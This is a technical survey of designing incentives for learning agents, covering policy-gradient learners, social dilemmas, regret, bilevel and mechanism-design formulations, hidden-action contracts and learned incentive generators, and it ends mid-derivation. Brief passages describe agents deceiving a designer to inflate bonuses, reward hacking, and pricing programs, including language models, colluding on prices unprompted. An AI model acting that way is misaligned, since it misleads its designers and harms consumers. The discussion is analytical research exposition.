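# Learning to set incentives for learning agents in repeated interaction

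## What does it mean to set incentives for agents that are still learning?

Incentive design is the use of rewards, payments, fines or taxes to influence what other people or programs do. Examples include road tolls, subsidies for a new technology and cheap electricity at night. It is closely related to mechanism design, the branch of economics that asks which rules will lead self-interested people to a good outcome. People and learning programs seldom work out the best response to a rule, although textbooks usually assume they do. They start with some behaviour, see what reward it brings, and gradually shift towards whatever brings more. The party setting the incentives is often learning too. It does not know in advance what effect each reward will have, and has to find out by observing agents whose behaviour is still changing.

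Researchers call that party a planner, principal, mediator or leader, depending on their field, and *designer* covers all of these. An *agent* is a person or program that chooses actions for its own reward and changes its behaviour with experience. Its *base reward* is what the environment gives it before the designer does anything. An *incentive* is whatever the designer adds to or subtracts from the base reward, and a *payment* is an incentive that is never negative. The designer has its own goal, often *social welfare*, which is the sum of all agents' rewards.

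### The loop

The interaction repeats four steps:

1. The designer sets an incentive, or a rule that attaches an incentive to each thing an agent might do.
2. The agents act.
3. Each agent collects its base reward plus the incentive and adjusts its behaviour.
4. The designer observes some part of this and revises the incentive.

Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, put the agents' half of the loop into one line:

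$$\pi_{t+1} \sim f(\,\cdot \mid \pi_t,\; r + u_t)$$

Here $\pi_t$ is how the agents behave in round $t$, $r$ is their base reward, $u_t$ is the incentive, and $f$ is the learning rule that maps current behaviour and reward to the next round's behaviour. The designer controls only $u_t$ and cannot change the agents' behaviour directly.

The agents' learning under a fixed incentive is the *inner loop*, and the designer's revisions to that incentive are the *outer loop*. Letting the inner loop settle before each revision is cautious but can take an enormous amount of experience. The designer in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) therefore revises the incentive on the same timescale as the agents revise their behaviour. Real agents are also hard to reset, so the designer that Huang and colleagues study can practise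 on simulated agents without limit but gets only one run with the real ones.

### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, the learner tries actions and shifts towards those that were rewarded. It does this by adjusting its *policy*, a rule that gives a probability for each action in each situation. With only two actions, cooperate and defect, a single number $\theta$ can represent a policy. The probability of cooperating is then $p = e^{\theta}/(1+e^{\theta})$, which is one half at $\theta = 0$ and approaches one as $\theta$ grows.

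A *policy-gradient* learner changes $\theta$ in small steps in whichever direction raises its expected reward $J$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta), \qquad \nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; Q(s,a)\big]$$

The step size is $\eta$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the learner can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The formula on the right is useful in practice because the learner can estimate it from experience alone. The learner acts, records the rewards that follow, and makes each action more likely in proportion to their total.

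When several agents share an environment, the standard model is a *Markov game*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of the next state from the current state and everyone's actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. Agent $i$ tries to maximise its expected discounted reward $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_i^t]$, where $\gamma$, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that an agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem only as long as the others keep their policies fixed. If they are learning too, the same action can earn different rewards at different times, and a designer who keeps revising the incentives is another source of change.

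### The prisoner's dilemma, with and without a bonus

The smallest useful example has one state and one decision. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives one player's reward, and the game is symmetric.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 4 | 1 |

Defecting earns 1 more in either column. Players who care only about their own reward therefore both defect and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both cooperated. This is a *social dilemma*, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) uses these payoffs and splits the reason to defect into greed, the gain from exploiting a cooperator ($4-3=1$), and fear, the gain from not being the lone cooperator ($1-0=1$).

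Suppose the designer pays a bonus $b$ to anyone who cooperates. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns $3+b$ and defecting earns 4. Against a defector, cooperating earns $b$ and defecting earns 1. Any bonus above 1 therefore makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. The threshold depends on the payoffs. Garrido-Merchán's version of the game gives the lone defector 5, which raises greed to 2, so the bonus has to exceed 2.

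For players who work out their best reply, that is the whole story. For players who learn, the size of the bonus matters as well. If one player cooperates with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, the first player's expected reward, bonus included, comes to

$$1 + 3q + (b-1)\,p$$

and its policy gradient is $(b-1)\,p(1-p)$. The sign depends only on whether $b$ exceeds 1, but the speed depends on by how much. Take a step size of 0.01 and 4,000 updates, the settings of Baumann and colleagues' experiments, and a player that starts out cooperating half the time. Following this gradient without a bonus, it ends up cooperating about 3% of the time. A constant bonus of 2 brings it to about 97%. A bonus of 1.1 brings it only to about 72%, although a player who calculated would have switched to cooperation at once.

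### Equilibrium and regret

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. In symbols, $u_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*)$ for every agent $i$ and every alternative $\pi_i$, where $\pi_{-i}^*$ is the other agents' policies. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

Other games have several equilibria, which can make the designer's job easier. In the stag hunt that Huang and colleagues use, two hunters who cooperate get 5 each, two gatherers get 2 each, a lone hunter gets nothing and a lone gatherer gets 4. Hunting together and gathering together are both equilibria. Hunting gives a higher expected reward than gathering only if the other player hunts more than two thirds of the time, so two learners who both start well below that threshold will learn to gather. A designer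 can pay them to hunt until they are both past the threshold and then stop, because their base rewards will keep them hunting.

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma has no such support. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025), which studies very large populations of agents, makes the general point that if the desired behaviour is not an equilibrium of the base rewards, agents will abandon it unless the incentive stays above zero. A bonus for cooperating would cost the designer money every round, forever. A fine of more than 1 for defecting changes the players' choice just as well and costs nothing once nobody defects, though the threat must stay in place.

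Equilibrium describes where play might rest. It leaves open whether learners get there, and for that the literature mostly uses *regret*, which compares what an agent earned over $T$ rounds with what its best single action would have earned against the same opponents:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T) = \max_{a'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u_i(a', a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a^t)\big]$$

An agent is a *no-regret learner* if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, so that its average regret per round tends to zero. Many standard algorithms have this property. The assumption appeals to a designer because it concerns only the agent's results, so the designer doesn't need to know how the agent learns. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) counts the designer's payments among the rewards used to compute regret, which lets the designer influence a no-regret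 learner by paying it. With a bonus of 1.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, each defection earns the player exactly 0.5 less than cooperating would have. If the player's regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 100, it can have defected at most 200 times.

### The two-level problem

The designer's task can be stated precisely as a variant of a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a choice and the followers see it and respond. The leader anticipates their response and picks the commitment whose consequences it prefers. In incentive design, the leader commits to a function, such as "1.5 to whoever cooperates", so what it hands over depends on what the followers then do. Yang and colleagues call this a *reverse* Stackelberg game.

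Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, give a recent formal statement. Simplified a little, it reads

$$\max_{x}\; V(\pi) - w\,C(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_i \in \arg\max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i';\, r_i + x_i) \;\text{ for every agent } i$$

where $x$ is the incentive, $V$ measures how much the designer likes the resulting behaviour, $C(x)$ is the cost of the incentive and $w$ is the weight the designer puts on that cost. The constraint is itself an optimisation, one for each agent, on base reward plus incentive. Hence the name *two-level* (or bilevel) *problem*. In Wei and colleagues' model the agents do not affect one another and only the designer cares about their joint behaviour. In a Markov game each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies as well.

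Without the cost term, there would be little to solve. Zhang, Farina and colleagues observe that a designer with an unlimited budget can pay the agents to do anything. Baumann and colleagues note that another easy solution is to add all the others' rewards to each agent's own, so that everyone has the same goal. In the prisoner's dilemma, this costs 6 a round once both players cooperate, while a bonus just above 1 for each player costs a little over 2.

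Suppose the designer in that example maximises the sum of base rewards minus the bonuses it pays. With a bonus below 1, both players defect and the objective is 2. With a bonus of exactly 1, they are indifferent. If they break the tie in the designer's favour (a *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium), the objective jumps to $6-2=4$, then falls as the bonus rises above 1. If they break it against the designer (the *weak* version), the designer has to offer slightly more than 1, and no bonus is exactly optimal because a smaller excess is always better. In both cases the designer wants a bonus at or just above 1, where the objective jumps. Below 1 the objective is flat, so a designer who tries 0.3 and then 0.4 and looks only at the players' final behaviour sees no difference.

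Agents that are still learning call for a different constraint. Yang and colleagues write the agents' behaviour as the output of a learning procedure that starts from their present policies and runs on the modified reward:

$$\hat\theta_i = \mathrm{RL}(\theta_i^0;\, r_i + x_i)$$

Huang and colleagues also drop the assumption that agents have finished optimising. They score the designer on the agents' behaviour after a fixed number of rounds, minus everything it spent over those rounds. This makes the problem harder, since the outcome now depends on where the agents started and how long they have had to learn. It also removes the cliff at $b=1$. The learners in the prisoner's dilemma above change $\theta$ by $\eta(b-1)p(1-p)$ at each step, which varies smoothly with $b$. With a bonus of 0.4, the agents still move towards defection, but more slowly than with 0.3. A designer that can see this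 difference in the agents' updates can tell which way to change the bonus, and the methods that anticipate the agents' learning rely on this.

### What the designer knows

Published methods differ most in what they let the designer know at the start.

Some methods give the designer the agents' learning rule. Yang and colleagues assume that agents learn by some gradient method, and their designer runs a copy of each agent's update to see how the incentive would change it. The designer doesn't need a model of the environment. Baumann and colleagues' designer also has access to the agents' parameters, which they admit is restrictive, since agents may have reason to hide them. When the parameters are hidden, they propose estimating them from each agent's actions. A designer is much more likely to have this kind of knowledge when the agents are programs in a simulation than when they are taxpayers.

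A second group of methods assumes that the designer knows the agents' rewards but not their learning rule. Zhang, Farina and colleagues assume the designer knows the game, including its payoffs, and an upper bound on the agents' regret, but nothing else about how the agents choose. Huang and colleagues object that achieving no regret usually requires careful processing of the whole history, while people rely heavily on recent experience. They instead assume that agents update using only their current policy and current reward, which covers common policy-based algorithms that the no-regret assumption excludes. But their designer needs a finite list of candidate learning rules that includes the true one.

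*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) studies the hardest version, in which the designer knows its own goal and who can do what and when, but doesn't know what the agents value and sees only one outcome per round. The paper proves that the designer can still learn enough to steer no-regret agents to the equilibrium, among those of a certain kind, that best serves its goal, with average payments that shrink towards zero. The agents must be no-regret in a stronger sense than usual, separately under each of the signals the designer can show them before play.

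Payments make this possible. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, study a player who cannot make payments and can influence a no-regret opponent only through its own moves. They construct two games that look identical to the player and differ only in the opponent's payoffs. Whatever strategy the player uses, in one of the two games some no-regret opponent will keep it a fixed amount per round below the value it could have secured by committing to a strategy, however long they play. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) shows that a designer who can make payments can learn any no-regret agents' preferences without knowing in detail how they behave. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, if players switch to cooperating when the bonus for it passes 1, the designer has measured how much they preferred defecting.

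### Agents that see the designer coming

All of this assumes that the agents adapt to the current incentive without considering how their behaviour will affect the next one. An agent that does consider this may act quite differently, because it has a reason to mislead the designer.

Suppose a designer starts with a bonus of zero for cooperating and raises it by 0.1 after every defection. An agent that merely adapts will start cooperating soon after the bonus passes 1. An agent that has worked out the designer's rule will also consider how defecting affects later bonuses. At a bonus of 1.1, one more defection loses it 0.1 now but adds 0.1 to every later bonus. If it values each round at 0.9 times the one before, those later gains are worth 0.9 today, so it keeps defecting until the bonus reaches about 1.9. The designer ends up paying nearly twice what it needed to, because the agent defected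 in order to raise the bonus.

*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) analyses this situation in general. The agent knows the designer's learning algorithm and maximises its discounted reward over all rounds, so the designer in effect commits to the algorithm that produces the incentives, not to any single incentive. Strategic play by the agent seems to do more damage in some games than in others. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) cites earlier work in which such play can defeat learning in some games, but finds in its own average-case analysis that an uninformed leader can learn effectively against a fully informed follower in most games.

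As a remedy, Haghtalab and colleagues propose that the designer react slowly. If the designer waits $D$ rounds before responding to each action, an agent with discount factor $\gamma$ can gain at most $\gamma^D/(1-\gamma)$ from a deception, when each round's reward lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a delay of 50 rounds, that is about 0.05, so the agent's reply will earn within about 0.05 of what its honest best reply would. The designer still has to handle slightly wrong replies, and it learns everything 50 rounds late.

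## What does mechanism design contribute, and what changes when agents learn?

Mechanism design starts with the result a designer wants and works backwards to the rules that will produce it. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, traces the field to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who in the 1960s and early 1970s studied how an economy can allocate resources when the relevant information is scattered among people with their own goals. In an auction, for example, the seller may want the item to go to whoever values it most, but only the bidders know how much they value it, and they may have reasons to misstate this.

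Economists call an agent's private information its *type*. A *mechanism* consists of the messages or actions available to each agent and a rule that turns everyone's choices into an outcome and payments. The incentive functions described so far are a limited kind of mechanism, because the designer changes only the rewards. The classical theory gives the conditions the rules must meet if agents respond to them as well as they can.

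### Truthful reports and willing participants

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a bidder who values the item at 10 when the highest rival bid is 7. An honest bid of 10 wins, costs 7 and leaves a gain of 3. A bid of 12 gives the same result, and a bid of 5 loses the item. If the bidder values the item at 5 instead, an honest bid loses and costs nothing, while a bid of 8 wins and leaves the bidder 2 worse off. An honest bid is never worse than any other, because the bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price it pays if it does.

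A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if no agent can gain by misreporting its type. In the strong version, honesty is best whatever the others report. The weaker Bayesian version requires only that honesty is best on average over the others' possible types, provided they are honest too. Novikov gives the classical theorem that if a rule must handle every possible ranking of three or more outcomes, it can be proof against lying only if one agent dictates the result. Payments make the problem easier, because the designer then knows at least that everyone prefers more money to less.

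The agents must also be willing to take part. A mechanism is *individually rational* if honest participation leaves each agent at least as well off as staying away. Suppose the seller charges 4 to enter the auction. Anyone who has entered still does best by bidding honestly, so the auction remains incentive compatible. But the bidder who values the item at 10 and expects a rival bid of 7 would pay 4 for a gain of 3, so that bidder will not enter.

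The *revelation principle* greatly narrows the designer's search. If agents produce some result in equilibrium under any rules, the designer can get the same result by asking for their types under rules that make honest answers an equilibrium. For example, in a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. If there are two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, each bids half its value in equilibrium. The seller could instead ask for their values and enter half of each answer as that bidder's bid. Honest answers then lead to the same winner and price. Lying has the same effect as deviating from the equilibrium bid in the original auction, so it doesn't raise a bidder's expected profit if the other bidder is honest. Novikov points out that the principle guarantees that a truthful equilibrium exists but not that it is the only one, which matters when agents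 learn.

### Contracts when the designer cannot see the action

Sometimes an agent hides what it does rather than what it knows. For example, an employer may see whether a project succeeded but not how hard anyone worked. The designer can then offer a *contract*, which sets a payment for each outcome.

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent can work, which costs it 0.8, or idle, which costs nothing. Work leads to a good outcome 90% of the time and idling 10%. A good outcome is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the designer. An unpaid agent idles, and the designer gets 0.16 on average. If the designer pays 1 for a good outcome, the agent expects $0.9-0.8=0.1$ from working and the same from idling. If the agent breaks this tie in the designer's favour, it works and the designer keeps $0.9\times(1.56-1)=0.5$ on average.

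A designer who could see the action would pay 0.8 for work and keep 0.6. A designer who cannot see it keeps 0.1 less, and the agent gets the difference, because payments in this model cannot be negative. Economists call this restriction *limited liability*. Without it, the designer could pay the agent 0.9 for a good outcome and charge 0.1 for a bad one, which would also make work just worthwhile but cost only 0.8 on average.

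With more actions and outcomes, the designer can solve a small linear program for each action to find the cheapest contract that makes the agent prefer it, then choose the action that leaves the designer the most after payment. Because the agent reports nothing in this problem, incentive compatibility here means obedience, which requires that the agent prefer the action the designer wants.

### Does truthfulness matter for reinforcement-learning agents?

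Yang and colleagues argue that incentive compatibility, though central to auctions, does not in general apply to complex simulations with reinforcement-learning agents. They give three reasons. First, private preferences may not make sense in the application, as in a social dilemma whose payoffs everyone knows. Second, agents may have no fixed private valuations to report, because their preferences are defined by their reward functions, which the designer keeps changing. Third, researchers use such simulations to study how behaviour changes over time, not to find equilibria.

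The first reason holds in cases like the prisoner's dilemma with known payoffs, where neither player has anything to report. The second is weaker because it treats the base reward and the incentive as one thing. A bidder's total payoff also changes when the seller changes the payment rule, but the item is still worth 10 to the bidder. If the base reward is private and the designer's decision depends on it, the designer still has to get agents to report it truthfully, even when the incentive changes.

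The third reason describes what researchers want from a simulation, but agents can still discover lies that increase their reward. They can do this by trial and error, without understanding the rules. In a first-price auction, a learner that bids its full value gains nothing when it wins. It gains more when it wins with a lower bid, so it learns to understate its value. Garrido-Merchán describes reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in ways its designer did not intend, as a failure of incentive compatibility.

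Agents can also misreport through their actions. One of Yang and colleagues' test environments is a simulated economy in which agents of differing skill pay taxes. Economists have modelled income tax since the 1970s as a problem of private information about ability. The tax office does not ask workers how able they are, but a skilled worker who earns less to pay a lower rate is still misreporting their ability, much like the prisoner's dilemma agent that kept defecting to be offered a bigger bonus.

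So the argument holds only when the designer already knows every fact about the agents that its decision depends on. It fails when only the agent knows some of those facts, such as a driver's destination or a firm's costs. Participation matters again once agents can leave, as firms often can but simulated agents usually cannot. Obedience always matters, because an incentive is useless unless it makes the wanted action worth choosing.

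### A case where private information returns

Drivers tell a routing app where they are going, and it suggests a route to each. *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games* (Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) trains a neural network to make such recommendations in any Markov game where each player's rewards depend on a private type. The network takes the reported types and returns a recommended policy for each player. The mechanism uses no payments, and the designer plays no part after the recommendations are made.

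Checking for lies alone would not be enough. A driver could name a false destination so that the app sends other cars elsewhere, then ignore its own recommendation and take the empty road. Guresti and colleagues therefore bound what an agent can gain by lying and disobeying together:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\max_{\pi_i',\,\tau_i'} U_i\big(\pi_i',\, M_{-i}(\tau_i',\tau_{-i});\, \tau_i\big) - U_i\big(M(\tau);\,\tau_i\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

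Here $\tau$ is the list of true types, $\tau_i'$ is agent $i$'s false report, $\pi_i'$ is whatever policy it then follows, $M$ is the mechanism and $U_i$ is the agent's total reward. A second constraint limits how much an agent can gain by not participating. Training subtracts penalties for both gains from social welfare, and additional networks estimate these gains while the mechanism is still changing.

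Compared with the same learning algorithms trained for welfare alone, the penalised mechanisms achieved somewhat less welfare in repeated versions of two small matrix games, but left agents less to gain from misreporting. In one game, Chicken, the gain from misreporting was several times larger without the penalties. In a lane-changing game with 15 or 30 drivers, most of the penalised versions also achieved higher welfare. Guresti and colleagues suspect that searching for profitable deviations makes the algorithm explore more.

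The mechanism secures participation by threat. If one agent opts out, the others receive policies that hurt it as much as possible. Carrying out that punishment may not be in the others' interest, but Guresti and colleagues respond that the policies would be code, which is hard to rewrite during a drive.

### Optimising the rules against a predicted equilibrium

People can work out good rules by hand only in fairly simple problems. In 2002 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed *automated mechanism design*, in which a computer searches for rules suited to a particular problem. Later researchers represented an auction as a neural network that outputs the winner and the payments. They trained it to raise revenue while penalizing the average amount a bidder could gain by lying. Novikov notes that such numerical methods do not guarantee an optimal result.

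*Deep Incentive Design* extends this approach from auctions to any problem that the designer can write as a one-shot game with a table of payoffs. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, illustrate the problem with a father who wants his children, Alice and Bob, to put up a Christmas tree. Each can help or not. If both help, the tree goes up. If only one helps, it either goes up or burns down, with equal chances. The father comes home and sees only the tree, so he can promise payments only for what has become of it. The method works as follows:

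1. The *context* describes one instance of the problem. For the tree it consists of what helping costs each child, the chance of each outcome, and what each outcome is worth to the father.
2. A neural network, the *mechanism generator*, reads the context and outputs the rules, in this case a payment to each child for each outcome. Together with the context, the payments define a game between the children.
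3. A second network predicts how the players will behave in that game. Earlier researchers showed how to train such a network on a wide range of games, and its weights stay frozen.
4. The designer's loss follows from the predicted behaviour. For the father, it is the payments minus the value of the outcome.
5. The gradient of the loss passes backwards through the frozen network into the payoffs, and from there into the generator's weights, which move a small step to reduce the loss.

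With $\phi$ for the generator's weights, $G$ for the game's payoffs, $\sigma^*$ for the predicted play and $L$ for the loss, the last step uses the chain rule:

$$\frac{dL}{d\phi} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma^*}\,\frac{d\sigma^*}{dG}\,\frac{dG}{d\phi}$$

The middle factor, $d\sigma^*/dG$, measures how equilibrium play shifts when the payoffs change, and it is the reason Thoma and colleagues avoid Nash equilibrium. Nash equilibria are hard to compute, a game may have several unconnected ones, and a small change in the rules can make some vanish and others appear. They use *correlated equilibrium* instead. Imagine a mediator that draws a combination of actions from a known distribution $\sigma$ and tells each player only its own part, much as a traffic light does. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying. Written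 with a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, the condition for a player $p$ told to play $a$ and tempted by $a'$ is

$$\sum_{a_{-p}} \sigma(a, a_{-p})\,\big[G_p(a', a_{-p}) - G_p(a, a_{-p})\big] \le \varepsilon$$

In a *coarse* correlated equilibrium, players must decide whether to obey before they hear their instruction, which rules out fewer distributions. Both conditions are linear in $\sigma$, so the distributions that satisfy each one form a convex set. Exactly one distribution in that set has maximum entropy, so it spreads play as evenly as the constraints allow. It changes continuously with the payoffs as long as $\varepsilon$ is above zero, and Thoma and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.01. The average play of no-regret learners approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

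They tested the method on three kinds of two-player game. In the contract task, the generator sets payments for outcomes, as in the tree example. In the second task, it receives a random target distribution of play and must design a game whose equilibrium matches it. In the scheduling task, two players choose which machines will run their jobs, which typically take about one unit of time each, and the generator sets taxes so that the last machine finishes sooner. For each task and type of equilibrium, one trained generator handled games with 2 to 16 actions per player, or 2 to 12 in the scheduling task.

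The table compares the play that the frozen network predicted with the play that a conventional solver computed almost exactly. The percentages are the share of games in which the intervention did no harm.

| Task and measure | Equilibrium | Predicted play | Solver's play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts: designer's gain over paying nothing | correlated | 0.25 (79%) | 0.05 (52%) |
| | coarse | 0.33 (83%) | 0.20 (75%) |
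| Matching a target: distance from it (lower is better) | correlated | 0.056 | 0.175 |
| | coarse | 0.043 | 0.071 |
| Scheduling: change in finishing time (lower is better) | correlated | −0.339 (88%) | −0.096 (57%) |
| | coarse | −0.211 (99%) | −0.050 (84%) |

In the matching task, a game that leads to evenly spread play scores 0.400, so the generator learned something useful. But every result gets worse under the solver. With correlated equilibrium, four fifths of the predicted gain from contracts disappears, and in nearly half the games the designer would have done better to pay nothing. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the generator may have learned to exploit errors in the frozen network, and they propose training that network further on the games the generator produces. A local search starting from the learned contracts raised the 0.05 to 0.29, so there were better contracts close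 to the learned ones.

Size is another limit, because the computation grows with the number of combinations of actions, which is about a million for five players with 16 actions each.

### Contracts over many steps

Ivanov and colleagues study the hidden-action problem in a Markov decision process, an environment whose state changes as the agent acts. At each step the designer sees the state and offers a contract. The agent sees both and chooses an action. The designer then sees the outcome but not the action. The outcome determines the payment and affects the next state.

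If the designer's policy is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. If the agent's way of responding to contracts is fixed, so does the designer. The algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Start with any policy for the designer, such as paying nothing.
2. Find the agent's best response to it. This response must cover every contract that the designer might offer in each state, including those it does not currently offer.
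3. Find the designer's best policy against that response.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the designer's policy stops changing.

Ivanov and colleagues prove that when the interaction lasts $T$ steps, the algorithm takes at most $T+1$ rounds to reach a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which both policies are optimal from every state, even states that play never reaches. After the first round, both policies are optimal at the last step, because nothing follows it. After the second round, they are also optimal at the step before it, and so on back to the start. If there is no final step to work back from, the algorithm may not converge.

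Subgame perfection rules out threats that the designer would not want to carry out. Suppose the worker from the earlier example faces the same choice twice. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the designer pays 1 for each good outcome and keeps 0.5 per round, for a total of 1. If it could commit in advance, it would threaten to pay nothing in the second round after a bad first one. The agent would then have more to lose, so a payment of 0.9 would be enough to make it work in the first round. Ivanov and colleagues put the designer's total at 1.04, though it is nearly 1.06 if one counts the good outcomes that an unpaid agent still produces one time in ten. But even an agent that works has a bad first round one time in ten, and the designer must then punish it at a cost to both. An agent that is still learning makes more mistakes that trigger this punishment, so Ivanov and colleagues prefer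 the equilibrium without threats.

In larger problems, neural networks estimate the long-run value of each action to the designer and the agent. The designer picks the action it wants and solves the linear program for the cheapest contract that makes the agent choose it. This requires access to the agent's value estimates during training. In random decision trees with 1,023 states, the designer's earnings from the learned contracts were within about 2% of the optimum when the agent responded perfectly. The designer's target was the optimal action in only about 90% of states, so most of the errors probably did little harm.

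In the multi-agent experiment, two agents, red and blue, play the Coin Game, moving on a 7×7 grid for 50 steps while coins of both colours appear. A coin of an agent's own colour is worth 1 to it and any other coin 0.2, so total reward is highest when each leaves the other's coins alone, but agents that learn selfishly take them. The designer recommends an action to each agent and pays those that comply, aiming to make compliance the best choice whatever the other agent does. After training the designer, Ivanov and colleagues fixed its policy and trained new agents from scratch against it. These agents followed the recommendation in 80% to 90% of states and came close to the best possible welfare, with payments equal to just over 30% of that welfare. Paying out the same budget as a fixed share of the agents' rewards achieved much less, because it overpaid in some states and underpaid in others.

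On a 3×3 grid, which should be easier, the contracts failed at first. New agents found policies that earned them 5% to 10% more than complying, and welfare was no better than with constant shares. Ivanov and colleagues would have missed the problem if they had looked only at the agents used in training. They suspect the cause was a simplifying assumption in training, that each agent either always follows the recommendations or always ignores them. Raising the payments by 10% of welfare restored near-optimal results.

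### What the equilibrium assumption leaves out

Some conclusions about equilibrium also hold for learners. Suppose drivers choose between a road that always takes an hour and one that takes $x$ hours when a fraction $x$ of them use it. In equilibrium everyone takes the second road and needs an hour. A planner would split them evenly, for an average of 45 minutes, so selfish choice makes the average trip 4/3 as long. Garrido-Merchán cites a theorem under which bounds on this kind of ratio also hold for the average results of no-regret learners, even if their behavior never converges. A designer can make the even split an equilibrium by charging a toll worth $x$ hours on the second road.

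Such a bound limits the damage but does not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. Ivanov and colleagues show why this can matter with a prisoner's dilemma in which the designer pays each player 1 if both cooperate. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for cooperating, 4 for a lone defector, 1 each for defecting), mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, because a player whose opponent cooperates now gets 4 either way. But if the opponent cooperates with probability $q$, cooperating earns $4q$ and defecting earns $1+3q$, so defecting is better unless $q=1$. Two learners who start short of full cooperation will therefore move away from it.

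Choosing the maximum-entropy equilibrium avoids the question of which equilibrium the learners will reach. In the stag hunt, where hunting together brings 5 each and gathering together brings 2, the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium has both players hunting 37% of the time, both gathering 26%, and one hunting while the other gathers the rest of the time. That averages about 3.1 per player. Two policy-gradient learners instead end up either both hunting, for 5 each, or both gathering, for 2 each, depending on where they started. Thoma and colleagues point out that their choice never gives the most optimistic estimate of the designer's result, but it does not give the most pessimistic one either.

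Learning can also lead to behaviour a designer would not have planned for. Novikov describes pricing programs, first simple reinforcement learners and later language models, that arrived at prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. The reinforcement learners did not communicate. Classical protections against collusion are designed for groups that agree to cheat, and these programs had made no agreement.

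An equilibrium calculation can also leave out most of what the designer spends. Suppose the designer of the stag hunt pays 3 to anyone who hunts alone. Hunting then beats gathering by exactly 1 whatever the other player does, so in equilibrium both hunt and the designer pays nothing. But suppose the players are two policy-gradient learners with a step size of 0.01 who start out hunting 10% of the time. On average, they need about 1,600 rounds before both hunt two thirds of the time, beyond which the base rewards alone favor hunting. By then the designer has paid about 1,730. If the agents learn half as fast, the designer pays twice as much.

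## How can a designer learn by anticipating the agents' updates?

An incentive changes what learning agents do only after they have learned from it. If a designer pays a bonus for cooperation in one round of the prisoner's dilemma, the players have already acted by the time they receive it. They then adjust their policies and cooperate slightly more often in the next round, when the designer may be offering a different incentive.

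A designer that uses ordinary reinforcement learning therefore gets almost no useful feedback. It treats each incentive as an action and makes that action more likely if high reward follows within the same episode (one complete play of the game). But the agents' policies stay fixed during an episode, so the welfare it observes doesn't reflect the incentives it has just given. If it also subtracts those incentives from its own reward, that deduction is the only effect it can detect. Yang and colleagues conclude that such a designer can learn only by luck, when an incentive from an earlier episode changes the agents' behaviour and the designer happens to give the same incentive again in the later episode where the improvement shows up.

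The designer can predict the agents' next update and choose incentives that make it a good one, instead of waiting for the agents to finish learning under each incentive. Researchers developed the main methods for this between 2017 and 2023 and tested them mostly on two to ten simple learners or small neural networks.

### Looking one update ahead

The rule that Baumann and colleagues published in 2018 assumes that each agent $i$ will next take one policy-gradient step on its total reward:

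$$\Delta\theta_i = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\big(V_i + U_i\big)$$

Here $V_i$ is the agent's expected base reward and $U_i$ is its expected incentive. The incentive depends on the designer's parameters $\phi$, which could be a single bonus or the weights of a neural network.

The designer wants to raise welfare, $V=\sum_i V_i$. Welfare depends on the agents' policies and not directly on $\phi$, so its derivative with respect to $\phi$ is zero. The designer therefore looks at welfare after the agents' next update. If the steps are small,

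$$V(\theta+\Delta\theta) \approx V(\theta) + \sum_i (\Delta\theta_i)^\top\, \nabla_{\theta_i} V(\theta)$$

On the right-hand side, only the steps $\Delta\theta_i$ depend on $\phi$, and only through the incentive. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\phi V(\theta+\Delta\theta) \approx \sum_i \eta\,\big(\nabla_\phi\nabla_{\theta_i} U_i\big)^\top\, \nabla_{\theta_i} V$$

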